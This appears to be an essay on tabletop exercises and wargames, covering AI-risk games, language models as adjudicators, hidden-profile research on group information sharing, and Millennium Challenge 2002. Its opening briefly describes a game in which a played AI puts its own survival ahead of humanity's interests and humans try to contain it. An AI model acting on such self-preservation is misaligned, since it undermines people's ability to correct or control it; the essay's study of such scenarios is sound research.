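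Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI and began by rolling dice for its values. The result was a system that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Rolling for the AI's values avoids an argument that no group of players could settle, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a powerful AI has the values its makers want. It also lets players explore different answers in different runs.

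As Adler points out, a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than he did. If the humans in such a game contain the AI, they may have shown only that they can outwit the person playing it.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a session that starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles include the company's leadership and safety team, the US government, China, and the press and public.

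One player compared a session of the AI Futures exercise that lasted more than six hours with an AI safety megagame (a game for many players in teams) that took an hour and a half. The two formats were fairly similar, and the player thought they had perhaps learned about as much from the short one. The player complained that in both games, people came up with creative strategies but the game master had time only for a quick guess at what each one would do.

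Gruetzemacher is less hopeful about short games. He told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising, which usually takes four or five hours, and that "it just doesn't work". Players can, however, finish an abbreviated version in about three hours. The two opinions may be compatible. Players can learn in 90 minutes that rivals tend to race, but if they sign a treaty in the second hour, they will probably need two more hours to find out whether it lasts.

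### What happened to the animals

Sentient Futures, which works on the future welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures exercise to test whether animal campaigners' strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. The group first ran the original to learn how it worked, then ran a version with a new scenario. After the group made further changes, 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers assigned roles according to players' expertise, and these included governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, funders and the media.

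The scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat. The European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken, so China offered a cage-free version. Campaigners organised a strike by vegan employees at a large AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked for a while. After the second round, news came that American laboratories had developed AGI. The company no longer needed the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

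By the last round of Sentient Futures' game, the United States and China were close to a world war and few players were still thinking about chickens. Earlier runs had ended in much the same way. Sentient Futures concluded that mass campaigns would have too little time to work, and that campaigners should build relationships with AI companies. However, it calls its starting forecast amateur and says the quality of the game was limited by how well participants understood their characters. The repeated ending may also come from the original exercise, which gives the American and Chinese governments leading roles.

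If the organisers ran the game again, they would require more of the actions to be about animals. They would certainly learn more about animal campaigning, but players would have less freedom. Because players could choose their actions freely, this game showed how easily a crisis between great powers can draw attention away from animals.

### One person ruling on everything

In each of these games, someone has to decide within minutes whether an untried action would work. The four teams in Intelligence Rising can take eight policy actions per turn between them. Because the actions are simultaneous, control may have to consider how the actions in any of 28 pairs affect each other. A dozen players with one action each would make 66 pairs. The hospital turn had only ten pairs, but one of them, the ministry's announcement and the network's decision to close, changed whom the city believed.

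The game master may have to rule on actions in fields they know little about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a game about future AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, and admit that ruling on players' actions in real time can be challenging. The facilitators had studied the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems. If a team bombs a rival's data centre, a computer scientist may have to decide whether the attack succeeds. Online games were even harder to run because facilitators had to follow many video chats and private messages at once.

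A hurried game master will probably choose whatever outcome sounds familiar, which is a problem when the game is about unfamiliar dangers. As in a matrix game, a mistaken ruling becomes part of the game's world and the players build on it. Players of Intelligence Rising can record disagreements with rulings in the debrief, but by then the game is over. A full-scale wargame can have a larger control team, though it takes days to play and months to plan.

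A language model can at least read eight actions quickly. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, proposed that models could do any of the work in such games, including the control team's, and released software called Snow Globe to do it. The model receives the history of the game and the players' plans, with an instruction to combine them into one account of the next month. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to produce events that no player ordered. According to *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, the software can respond to any move, but Hogan and Brennen found that weak responses repeated earlier output or invented plans that players had never proposed. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), a model ran role-playing games for nine volunteers, most of whom felt that it often misunderstood their intentions and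 that their choices had little effect. Its designers had given it only the recent actions, to keep its replies fast. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) made a more basic objection, that it is a "category error" to treat games played entirely by models as wargaming, which is a way of studying how people think. This is a good reason to keep human players, but it doesn't rule out using a model as adjudicator.

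The consistency of an AI judge's rulings is easier to measure than their correctness. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, took 378 player actions from nine games about a break-in by AI agents and kept the die rolls fixed, so that only the judge could change a result. Running the same AI judge a second time changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes when it set the odds freely, and 3 to 6 per cent when it could only adjust odds from a rulebook. In a game of 42 actions, about six outcomes would change on a second run if the judge set the odds freely.

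In Epstein's test, a panel of four AI judges overturned 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8. So 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other, and an analyst who looked only at the success rate would have missed most of these changes. The players followed a script whatever the judge decided. Real players would have reacted to each changed outcome, so two runs of the same game could have differed much more. Epstein tested only AI judges, and human game masters may be no more consistent.

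Teachers at the US Army War College work out the results of students' plans with help from a language model, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. They hear each team's plan, discuss the main results among themselves and then run the plans through the model, which writes an intelligence summary. They tell the model to rely on course and scenario material before anything from the internet. When the plans lead to large-scale combat, the teachers decide the outcome and the model writes the damage reports.

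## How does each format bring in knowledge from several fields?

At the Army War College, specialist teachers adjudicate their students' battles. Specialists can also write the scenario, brief the players, play one of the actors, advise a team or review the results. Their role determines when their knowledge enters the exercise, and therefore how much of the exercise it can still change.

### Six places for a specialist

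A specialist who helps to write the scenario can change which events happen and how fast, as the epidemic modellers did for the exercise in Munich. Without a specialist's help, the story may depend on something impossible, and every group that plays it will start from the same mistake. A specialist who only briefs the players has less influence on the story but more on the players, because they all learn the same fact at the same time. If nobody briefs them, they have to guess or spend much of the first turn finding out.

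A specialist who plays an actor from their own field can change what that actor attempts and which of the other players' plans draw objections. Without a specialist, the actor behaves as outsiders imagine it would. For example, computer scientists playing a hospital network will probably restore its servers before they check how many nurses are available.

An adviser helps a team without deciding for it. In the Halsey wargames at the US Naval War College, student officers play both sides of a possible war in the near future. Burns and colleagues report that faculty members advise the students, who choose their plans as a team. Advisers suit teams playing actors such as presidents, who have staff to tell them when a plan won't work. Without an adviser, a team can waste a turn on a plan that a junior official would have stopped. But a very confident adviser may end up making the team's decisions.

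An adjudicator's knowledge affects what happens in the game, so gaps in it do the most damage when players build on earlier results. A reviewer can change only the conclusions but has days to check them, while an adjudicator has minutes. If nobody reviews the results, an impossible route may end up in the final report, and readers who never saw the game could take it seriously.

The formats rely on these positions to different degrees:

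| Position | Scripted exercise | Seminar game | Matrix game | Free play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario author | Most important position | Writes the crisis and sometimes the later turns | Writes the opening situation and the actors' briefs | Writes the private briefs |
| Briefer | Presents prepared injects | Opens each turn and answers questions | Little used after the start | Little used after the start |
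| Player | Discusses the response | Most important position | Most important position, since players also supply the objections | Acts for one team and may hide what it knows |
| Adviser to a team | Seldom needed | Can act as the decision-maker's staff | Possible if several people share an actor | Useful to teams with technical choices |
| Adjudicator | Not needed during play | Sometimes sits on a panel | Rules on technical questions or picks a probability card | As important as the players |
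| Reviewer | Checks the proposed changes to the plan | Checks the recommendations | Checks the reasons behind each result | Checks control's rulings |

Organisers with only one epidemiologist have to choose when and in what role to use them. In a scripted exercise, the epidemiologist is most useful months beforehand. In free play, they are probably more useful on the control team than playing the health ministry, because a bad ruling about the disease affects every team, while a badly played ministry affects the others less.

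### Asking the expert

Matrix games have a rule, which Mouat calls "Ask the Expert", for bringing in specialists during the game. When an action depends on a technical question, a panel of experts decides whether it succeeds or how likely it is to succeed. The experts must explain their reasons fully and give reasons why the action might fail. Otherwise the players would have to accept a result they couldn't use in later arguments.

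Mouat limits the rule to technical subjects and advises against asking a panel how groups in conflict will respond to one another. He cites research by Green and Armstrong, who found that role-play often predicted decisions in conflicts better than experts did. Mouat attributes this to experts predicting what should happen, whereas people playing the two sides show what will happen. A conflict is also a chain of actions and reactions, so an expert who misjudges the first reaction will probably get the rest wrong too.

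In the invented hospital emergency, a security engineer can say whether the network could restore its telephones within a day. The engineer is less reliable at predicting whether the criminals will then lower their ransom demand or attack again, but the person playing the criminals can decide that.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) gives further reasons to be cautious about predicting behaviour. People's reactions depend on their perceptions, culture and beliefs, outsiders may understand local attitudes poorly, and each action can change the attitudes that shape the next reaction. But these problems also affect role-play. A player who knows nothing about extortion may be no better than the engineer at predicting a criminal's next move, and Mouat himself recommends choosing players who suit their roles.

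His limit also leaves some questions about behaviour to specialists. The number of patients who usually stay at home after a health warning, for example, doesn't depend on a conflict between two sides, and an epidemiologist may have figures from earlier outbreaks. A sensible group would use those figures for the patients and let the player in charge of the criminals decide what they do.

### When experts disagree with experts

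At the Naval War College's 2022 forum on adjudication, Pete Pellegrino said that when a game has subject-matter experts (SMEs) among both the players and the adjudicators, the result is quarrels he called "SME-on-SME violence".

In the college's big analytical games, the adjudicators and players may never meet. The adjudicators debate the players' orders among themselves and send back a situation report. The players are usually unhappy with the report, find fault with it and conclude that the adjudicators don't know what they are doing. Some lose interest in the game altogether because they no longer consider it realistic.

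Pellegrino attributed much of this to the fact that adjudicators know every team's orders, while players know only their own part. If the cybersecurity agency's engineer protects a server and control announces that it has failed, the engineer may reasonably think the ruling is nonsense. Control may know that the criminals bribed a technician, but it can't reveal that secret until after the game. More technical knowledge wouldn't settle this dispute.

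Other disputes come from differences in experience. Pellegrino said that officers mostly practise in peacetime, and he doubted that anybody could tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea. Experts on AI risk likewise have no direct experience of many of the dangers they discuss. Two of them may disagree with equal confidence because each is extrapolating from a different event.

The college tries to make its adjudication clear enough that players compete with one another rather than argue with the adjudicators. Players learn beforehand how adjudication works. In the Halsey games, every team can consult most of the tables used to decide combat. This prevents some arguments, but exercises on AI risk mostly lack such tables.

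Adjudicators also have little time. In a game with two moves a day, they have about two hours, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. Pellegrino's example was Global 14B, in which players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. If 20 adjudicators divided these up and had two hours, a third of it spent sorting, they would have a little over two minutes for each order and little chance to debate many of them properly.

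When experts from different fields disagree, the disagreement can be more useful than the ruling that settles it. Suppose an engineer says that the ordering system will be working tomorrow, and a hospital manager says that it will take a week. They may both be right, if the system will be running tomorrow but nurses won't trust it until they have seen it deliver. Control should ask each of them what "working" means and write down both answers, rather than compromising on four days.

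### Adding a field to an existing game

When specialists can't attend, or there are too few of them for every run, they can write a set of rules for other people to use. The OR Society (2024) lists a workshop on this approach, "Pop-up CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), at a British symposium on military operational research in July 2024.

Morshead Consulting, which ran the workshop, said that ordinary wargames between opposing forces struggle to represent specialist subjects such as chemical weapons, electronic warfare and medicine in any useful detail. It said that games designed around one of these subjects have the detail but struggle to show how the subject affects the wider battle. The company's product, SIDEARM, adds rules, tools and counters to an existing game.

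Richard Wood, a CBRN specialist at the company, had fitted SIDEARM to *Littoral Commander*, a commercial wargame that the US Marine Corps uses for learning. Workshop participants joined one of two opposing teams and played a few moves with the CBRN material and a few without it. They didn't need to know anything about wargames or CBRN.

Playing both versions is an easy way to find out whether a field matters to the decisions in a game. A designer could add a few rules about the disease to a game about the attack on the hospitals' computers and see whether the health ministry makes different decisions. If it doesn't, either the disease matters less than the designer thought or the rules don't represent it well, and an epidemiologist could probably tell which.

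The disadvantage is the same as with the booklet in Dstl's Contested, since an add-on covers only the effects that its author thought of.

### Facts that only one person knows

Even when the right specialists attend, they may not tell one another what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member of a group has facts that the others lack. The group can identify the best choice only by combining these facts.

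In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students at Miami University in Ohio choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, four of them bad. Candidate A also had eight good attributes and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good and eight neutral. The students read about the candidates, gave back the descriptions and then met in groups of four to choose one.

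In 18 of the groups, every student had read all the information, and 15 of these groups (83 per cent) chose A. In the other 38, each student had read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Each of the four students in a group had a different pair of good points, so together they had all eight. The experimenters had warned them that the others might have different information. Only seven of these 38 groups (18 per cent) chose A.

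Discussion often made matters worse. In the 21 of 38 groups where the descriptions had been written to make B look best to everyone, 61 per cent of students preferred B before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards. The seven groups that chose A all included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

Stasser and Titus gave two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Simple arithmetic shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose that each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. The chance that a group of four hears a fact is then:

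- known to all four: 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.760, or 76 per cent
- known to one: 0.3, or 30 per cent

Nobody in this calculation is hiding anything or being stubborn. The shared fact simply has four chances to come up.

Later studies mostly confirmed the pattern. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 after correction for measurement error (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member had known.

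A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found a larger gap. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Increasing a group from three members to eight typically made discussions longer and increased talk about shared facts, but didn't necessarily improve results. Inviting more specialists may therefore achieve little unless the way they talk also changes.

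### What helps

Groups seem much more likely to find the best option if they don't start by exchanging preferences. In an experiment in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), 40 per cent of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, but only 7 per cent did when they began with preferences. In a similar comparison in *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura, 2021), 55 per cent of groups succeeded when they did not exchange preferences at the start, and 22 per cent when they did.

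Groups also made better decisions when members knew who had which kind of information, or when they had to rank all the options instead of naming a favourite. In the 2012 meta-analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how many of the unshared facts a group brought up, but only at 0.25 with how much of its discussion focused on them. Mentioning every fact once may therefore matter more than discussing any of them at length.

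Disagreement helps a group when its members actually hold different views. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* and found that groups did better when their members started with different preferences than when they all preferred the same wrong option. Artificial disagreement has had mixed results. In one experiment, members who had to argue for an assigned candidate brought out more unshared facts but made no better decisions. In another, groups with a devil's advocate made better choices but had more personal friction.

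Nicholson and colleagues tried something closer to a game by asking groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, explain why and consider what to do about it. The groups then shared more information and made better choices. A seminar game with real adjudication gives players the same task in its second turn, but the adjudication supplies the failure they would otherwise have to imagine.

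Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail even if they shared every fact, because people stay loyal to their first choice. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) found that repeated facts had too much influence on people's judgements, even when the experimenters had explicitly told them to ignore the repetition. A facilitator who mentions the cyberattack at the start of every turn may therefore make it seem more important than the outbreak. Listing each fact once on the wall might help a little.

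### How far a laboratory resembles an exercise

An exercise should go better than these experiments in two respects. The students had just read their facts on a sheet of paper, and *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists overloaded memory as one reason why groups fail. A supply manager with 20 years' experience won't forget how fluid gets to a hospital. The other players also know whom to ask about it, whereas the students didn't know which of the others had read something useful.

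A discussion about AI may go worse than the experiment in other respects. The experimenters made sure that the four students together had all the facts they needed, but nobody can guarantee the same for a dozen people discussing AI. Each specialist also knows thousands of facts and has to guess which ones matter to someone else's problem.

The tasks in these experiments usually have a best answer, which an exercise may lack. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups overlook less information if they believe there is a demonstrably correct answer. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a stronger preference for shared facts in judgement tasks (0.86) than in tasks with a demonstrable answer (0.62), although only four studies covered judgement tasks. They also found that similar people shared somewhat more with one another, so a group chosen for its members' differences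 may share less.

It probably helps if some of the participants have met before. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes an experiment in which groups tried to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everybody had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the clues were split among the members. Dinner together the evening before an exercise might therefore help more than a longer briefing.

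The biggest difference is that hidden-profile groups must agree on one option, while players in many games don't have to. In a matrix game, one player can act on a fact that the other seven consider unimportant. They can object, but they can't simply move on to the next subject.

### Three facts about the fluid

In the hospital emergency, suppose that the group has to decide tonight where to send the last of the intravenous fluid. Everybody has the same table of admissions, which shows full hospitals in the west of the city and quiet ones in the east. Everybody also knows about the fake recording that tells patients to stay at home. Three people each know something more:

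| Specialist | Fact that nobody else knows | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | The recording went only to telephones in the east | The attack was smaller than people feared |
| Epidemiologist | Patients who stay at home with this disease often need a drip about three days later | Hospitals have a little time to prepare |
| Supply manager | After tonight, nobody can move the fluid for five days | It should go where patients need it now |

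The shared table fits a plan to send all the fluid west, and so does each fact on its own. Together, the three facts show that the eastern hospitals are quiet because their patients are hiding, and that many of those patients will arrive in three days. The fluid would then be in the wrong place, so the ministry should keep some for the east.

If each of the three specialists has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning their fact unprompted, the chance that all three facts come up is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If direct questions from the facilitator raise each specialist's chance to 80 per cent, the chance of hearing all three becomes 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent. These percentages are invented, and in a real conversation one fact may prompt another, but the example shows why waiting for three people to speak up is risky.

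The planners of a scripted exercise could interview all three and write an inject in which the eastern hospitals run out on the third day. Every group would then face the problem, but the planners would already have found it for them. If the planners asked each specialist only about the obvious parts of the job, the engineer would talk about malware and might never mention the telephone numbers. In the script, the fluid would then go west and nothing would go wrong.

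A seminar game is the format most likely to combine the facts before the decision, provided the facilitator collects them before anybody proposes a plan. In a session like RAND's, with one expert briefing and a table of senior officials, there might be nobody present who knows the other two facts.

In a matrix game, the supplier's action to send the fluid west succeeds because nobody can give a reason why the lorries would fail to arrive. When the epidemiologist then argues that patients crowd into the eastern hospitals on day three, somebody may ask why there are so many, which gives the engineer a reason to mention the telephones. The group discovers the route one action too late to help the patients, but the people studying the game still learn about it.

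Free play puts the three specialists on three different teams. The engineer's team wants to catch the criminals and may keep the telephone numbers secret, and the supplier may not want to admit that it can't move the fluid. Unless the teams make a deal, only control can put the facts together. Control will probably announce that the delivery went well unless it knows all three facts, in which case the eastern hospitals run out of fluid and the players learn something about how agencies fail to talk to one another.

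### Rank, jargon and secrecy

Mouat lists peer pressure and decisions concentrated in a formal hierarchy among the things that make a crowd stupid. At the Naval War College forum, Reid Pauly of Brown University described records of American Cold War wargames in which players laughed at or ignored those who suggested using nuclear weapons. Junior specialists have even more reason than those players to keep quiet.

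One remedy is for everybody to write a relevant fact on a card before the discussion starts, and for the facilitator to read the cards out. The most senior person gives an opinion last. Each card should state the writer's field but not their name or rank, because groups do better when they know which field a fact comes from.

Players may miss a fact that a specialist states in jargon. If the epidemiologist says that "case ascertainment has halved in the east", meaning that hospitals there are finding a smaller share of cases, the supply manager may hear that there are half as many cases. The facilitator can ask each specialist to finish by saying what another actor should do differently, such as "don't use the eastern figures to share out the fluid". Matrix games give players some practice at this because players must state a measurable effect.

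Secrecy is harder to deal with because it is often justified. The Naval War College sometimes has to separate its adjudicators by security clearance, which keeps them from combining their knowledge. Engineers at an AI company may be unable to describe a weakness that their employer hasn't fixed.

In such cases, specialists can work out an effect in private and give control only the result. The Swedish Defence Research Agency used a method that would allow this in a study of long-range weapons. According to The OR Society, the agency's analysts first simulated what several example weapons would do to targets such as bases and staging areas, then used the results to adjudicate a series of wargames. An AI company could similarly tell control how long an attack would take without explaining how the attack works. Players would have to accept the figure without hearing the reasoning behind it,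 so at least one other person with permission to see that reasoning should check the figure first.

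## Do open formats find routes that the designers did not script?

Even when a group shares everything its specialists know, it may identify only the dangers that the designers expected. People who favour open games hope that players will also find dangers the designers did not expect. Both this hope and the doubts about it are much older than exercises on AI.

### An argument in RAND's internal mail

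In 1964 three RAND researchers, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, circulated drafts about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes the Cold War as well suited to these games because two teams could play the superpowers and control could make up the other countries' actions. Levine still found the drafts relevant a generation later, and RAND published them as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

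The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a game needed at least two groups making decisions, each unable to see all of the others' plans or information. Teams in that position can misread a threat or call a bluff. An analyst working alone can't, because they already know what both sides mean. In the free-play version of the hospital emergency, the health ministry and the hospital network contradicted each other in public without planning to, because they had made their decisions separately.

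He also thought that games could show how obvious something is. Somebody who has hidden a face in a drawing can't help seeing it, so they can only find out how well it is hidden by showing the drawing to another person. A designer who has written an attack into a scenario has the same difficulty.

In a 1987 essay quoted in *Thomas Schelling* (2020), Schelling argued for games with an "impossibility theorem": nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". This is hard to dispute, but it supports games less strongly than it seems to, because designers who need other people's ideas could also send the scenario to five specialists and ask what it leaves out. The 2020 article even uses his remark to defend structured economic models, since a simple model of supply and demand also makes people consider causes they would otherwise have missed.

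Levine worried that players who had experienced one plausible story would come to think it probable, because they hadn't experienced the others. The players were also not the officials they imitated, and the scenarios could be far from current events, so the games might not even produce useful hypotheses. He expected readers to treat the results as evidence anyway, especially if somebody worded them like policy conclusions.

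Jones replied that designers could start from current news and add only future equipment. Greece and Turkey, for example, would probably still be quarrelling over Cyprus in a few years. He didn't think such scenarios were perfect, but he thought they were better than planning to fight the last war again. His advice is harder to follow in a game about AI, because the players may disagree about the future equipment itself.

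Two decades later, Jones (1985) insisted in *On Free-Form Gaming* that players be knowledgeable, because without such players a game was at best a training exercise and at worst useless. He admitted that the usefulness of games was difficult to measure, but took their continued use as a strong sign that people found them useful. Continued use is weak evidence of discovery, since people may also keep playing games because they enjoy them.

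Researchers could test several of these claims. To check Levine's worry about plausibility, they could ask players before and after the game how likely they think the story is. They could also compare players' decisions with those of real people in similar situations. To test whether games help with discovery, they could compare the players' ideas with a list written beforehand, and with the ideas of similar people who spent the same time thinking without a game. But they could not show that players had found something in a game that analysis never would, because further analysis might still find it.

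### The fleet that Red sank

Millennium Challenge 2002 is probably the best-known case of players upsetting the organisers' plans. Controllers put warships back into play after they had been sunk. Congress had ordered the experiment, and U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted to use it to assess a new concept called "rapid decisive operations". According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it combined live and simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. Blue represented American forces in 2007, and Red represented the forces of a fictional state on the Persian Gulf.

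Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red. He had objected to how the command reported an earlier exercise and, according to War on the Rocks, was promised that the next one would be "a free play and honest exercise". Just before the experiment, General Kernan, the head of the command, said publicly that the opposing force could win.

Van Riper explained his decisions in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, more of its ships were entering the Gulf, and Red had twice failed to start talks. He concluded he had to strike first. Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and signalled to pilots with lights from the control towers, so Blue had few radio messages to intercept. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds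 of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue didn't react. The next day Red attacked with ships, aircraft and missiles. According to OODA Loop, the targets were 16 warships and amphibious vessels.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and listed several major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. Control ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, control had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

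The officer's figures contained an error because a fault in the linked computer models had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by such a missile, the losses fell by one ship, a cruiser, so the attack had not depended on the fault.

An intelligence summary described much of Red's attack 12 days before it happened. Van Riper quotes the summary, dated 15 July, as judging that Red's training was consistent with aircraft and surface launchers hitting an important American ship at almost the same moment. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) notes that Van Riper used conventional forces against Blue's futuristic ones. The attack looks more like Schelling's hidden face than like something that could never have occurred to the designers. Red's players showed that Blue could still be unprepared for a danger that had already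 been described in writing.

### How control took over

On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The explanation was that live troops were about to carry out a landing, with only a 36-hour window for it, and Blue had not yet created the conditions for it. Control told some of Red's air defence units to turn on their radars, which would let Blue find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived.

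Control then scripted more of the exercise. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack four islands, control had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the general Van Riper was playing, so control scripted the general's location each day from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August.

Less famous restrictions may have limited what the players could find just as much. Red couldn't start major attacks at night because Blue didn't have enough staff for a night shift. Van Riper asked to have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft, but control refused because the computer processing Blue's deployment had too little memory to change it. Red's allies did carry out 13 successful terrorist attacks in the region, but Van Riper saw no sign that Blue had noticed them. He blamed this largely on a lack of adjudication, as nobody worked out the attacks' effects.

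The command had a reasonable case for putting the sunk ships back into the exercise. Thousands of people had come to practise operations that couldn't begin without the fleet, and the command needed to see the later stages of its concept as well as the first. In its own report, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledges that it eventually constrained Red's free play.

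Van Riper's strongest objection was that he found it hard to see how a scripted event could help anybody assess a concept. He was right, even if control was also right to continue. Control could return the ships to play for training, but Blue's later success against an enemy that had to follow control's orders was no evidence that the concept worked. Control could have recorded the attack as a result, restarted from the morning of 27 July with Blue on alert, and let Red look for another plan.

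His account gives only Red's side, and Red couldn't see everything Blue did. For instance, he criticises Blue for its lack of propaganda, but adds that controllers later told him Blue had produced a good deal that never reached Red's players. The experiment shows that a free-play team can find an effective plan that its opponents have failed to prepare for. No other group played the same scenario in a different format, so we can't tell whether players in a seminar or matrix game would have found the same plan or a better one.

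### What the Vancouver games found

Canadian defence scientists ran three exercises that they called matrix games for the people planning security at sea during the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. Zegers (2011), in *Matrix Game Methodology*, describes them:

| Date | Participants | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 22, from 8 organisations | 50 "critical issues", grouped into 7 themes |
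| November 2008 | 9 | Recommendations in 10 areas, including the use of floating barriers |
| June 2009 | 56, from 27 organisations, including 12 facilitators and observers | Written responses that planners could turn into operating procedures |

These exercises had little in common with the matrix games that Mouat describes. They had no adversary. The organisers wrote the injects beforehand and usually decided the outcomes as well. The rules let the facilitator settle disputes by weighing the arguments and rolling a die, but the facilitator never did this. The Australian defence scientists who had adapted the method from Engle's original later stopped calling it a matrix game.

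Even so, the participants found serious problems. In the first exercise, many of them didn't know how intelligence was supposed to pass between their organisations, so Zegers and his colleagues invited the intelligence agencies to the third. A scenario in the second showed that the planners couldn't protect some areas against certain threats without floating barriers, which they then used at the Olympics. Each team had to write down its actions, the resources it needed and any side effects. Zegers thinks this helped expose hidden assumptions.

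A largely scripted exercise can evidently uncover a great deal if it brings the right organisations together. But most of the published examples are gaps in a plan, such as an unclear procedure for sharing intelligence, rather than complete routes from a threat to a harm. The organisers also set out to examine the boundaries between organisations' responsibilities, so they probably expected some of the 50 issues to be of this kind. Without a list of what they expected beforehand, nobody can say how many were new. The game also had no opponent trying to get past the barriers.

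Zegers says his team usually put the planners' needs ahead of collecting rigorous data. That was surely right with an Olympics approaching, but it means there is better evidence that the exercises helped the planners than that they found routes the designers had not scripted.

In *Composing Effective Environments for Concept Exploration in a Multi-Agency Context*, Mitchard and Ng (2010) warn that an adjudicator in the argument-based version may do harm by ruling out a path because it seems unlikely, perhaps only by the standards of the adjudicator's own culture. They also cite research suggesting that experts generally fail to notice when a problem has moved beyond their expertise. They recommend keeping careful records of each decision so that researchers can later explore what would have happened if it had gone the other way.

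### Predicting decisions

The best-known experimental evidence for role-play comes from the research by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong that Mouat relies on. Connections UK's *Ammo Dump*, a reading list for wargamers, recommends one of Green's papers with the comment "Why Role Play works".

In a 2002 study, Green gave people descriptions of six real conflicts and compared ways of predicting the decisions. Role-players reached the actual decision 64 per cent of the time. Game theorists predicted it 37 per cent of the time, and people using only their own judgement 28 per cent. The role-players were mostly students, so Levine may have worried too much about players who don't resemble the people they represent.

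A later experiment by Green and Armstrong, published in 2011, bears more directly on Schelling's argument. They asked people to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation and then predict what would happen. Students were right 33 per cent of the time and more expert participants 31 per cent, only slightly better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. When separate people played the parties in the same conflicts, the groups reached the real decision 60 per cent of the time.

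Six or nine conflicts make a small sample, and the researchers chose them. When they prepared the descriptions, they also knew how each conflict had ended, so they could have included hints without meaning to.

The main limitation for studying discovery, however, is that the researchers supplied a short list of possible decisions, one of which was correct, so participants could not earn credit for a possibility that wasn't on the list. Exploration also sometimes requires players to depart from what the real people did, which makes their play less accurate as a forecast. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately gave up some accuracy by asking players to choose an unlikely action one time in ten.

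### A fair test of the formats

Millennium Challenge and the Vancouver games each used one format, and Green and Armstrong tested forecasts. To find out which format produces the most unscripted routes, researchers would have to run the same scenario in each format and count those routes.

Researchers could test this with the hospital emergency. Before recruiting anybody, the designers would write down every route they expected and seal the list. A second team of designers should also contribute to the list, because an incomplete one would make every format appear to find new routes. The researchers would then randomly assign specialists to a scripted exercise, a seminar game, a matrix game or free play, with an epidemiologist, a security engineer, a supply manager and a public communication specialist in every group.

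Members of a fifth set of groups would read the scenario and individually list routes, without playing, for as long as the others played. Testing Schelling's argument requires this comparison. If the people who only wrote lists found as many routes as the players did, the games' benefit would have come from having more people think about the problem, not from the play itself.

Afterwards, an editor would rewrite every route in the same plain style and remove any sign of the format it came from. Specialists who didn't know the format would compare each route with the sealed list and judge whether it was new. Other specialists would judge whether each step in their own field was feasible. The editor would also mix in some routes from the sealed list, to catch judges who call everything new.

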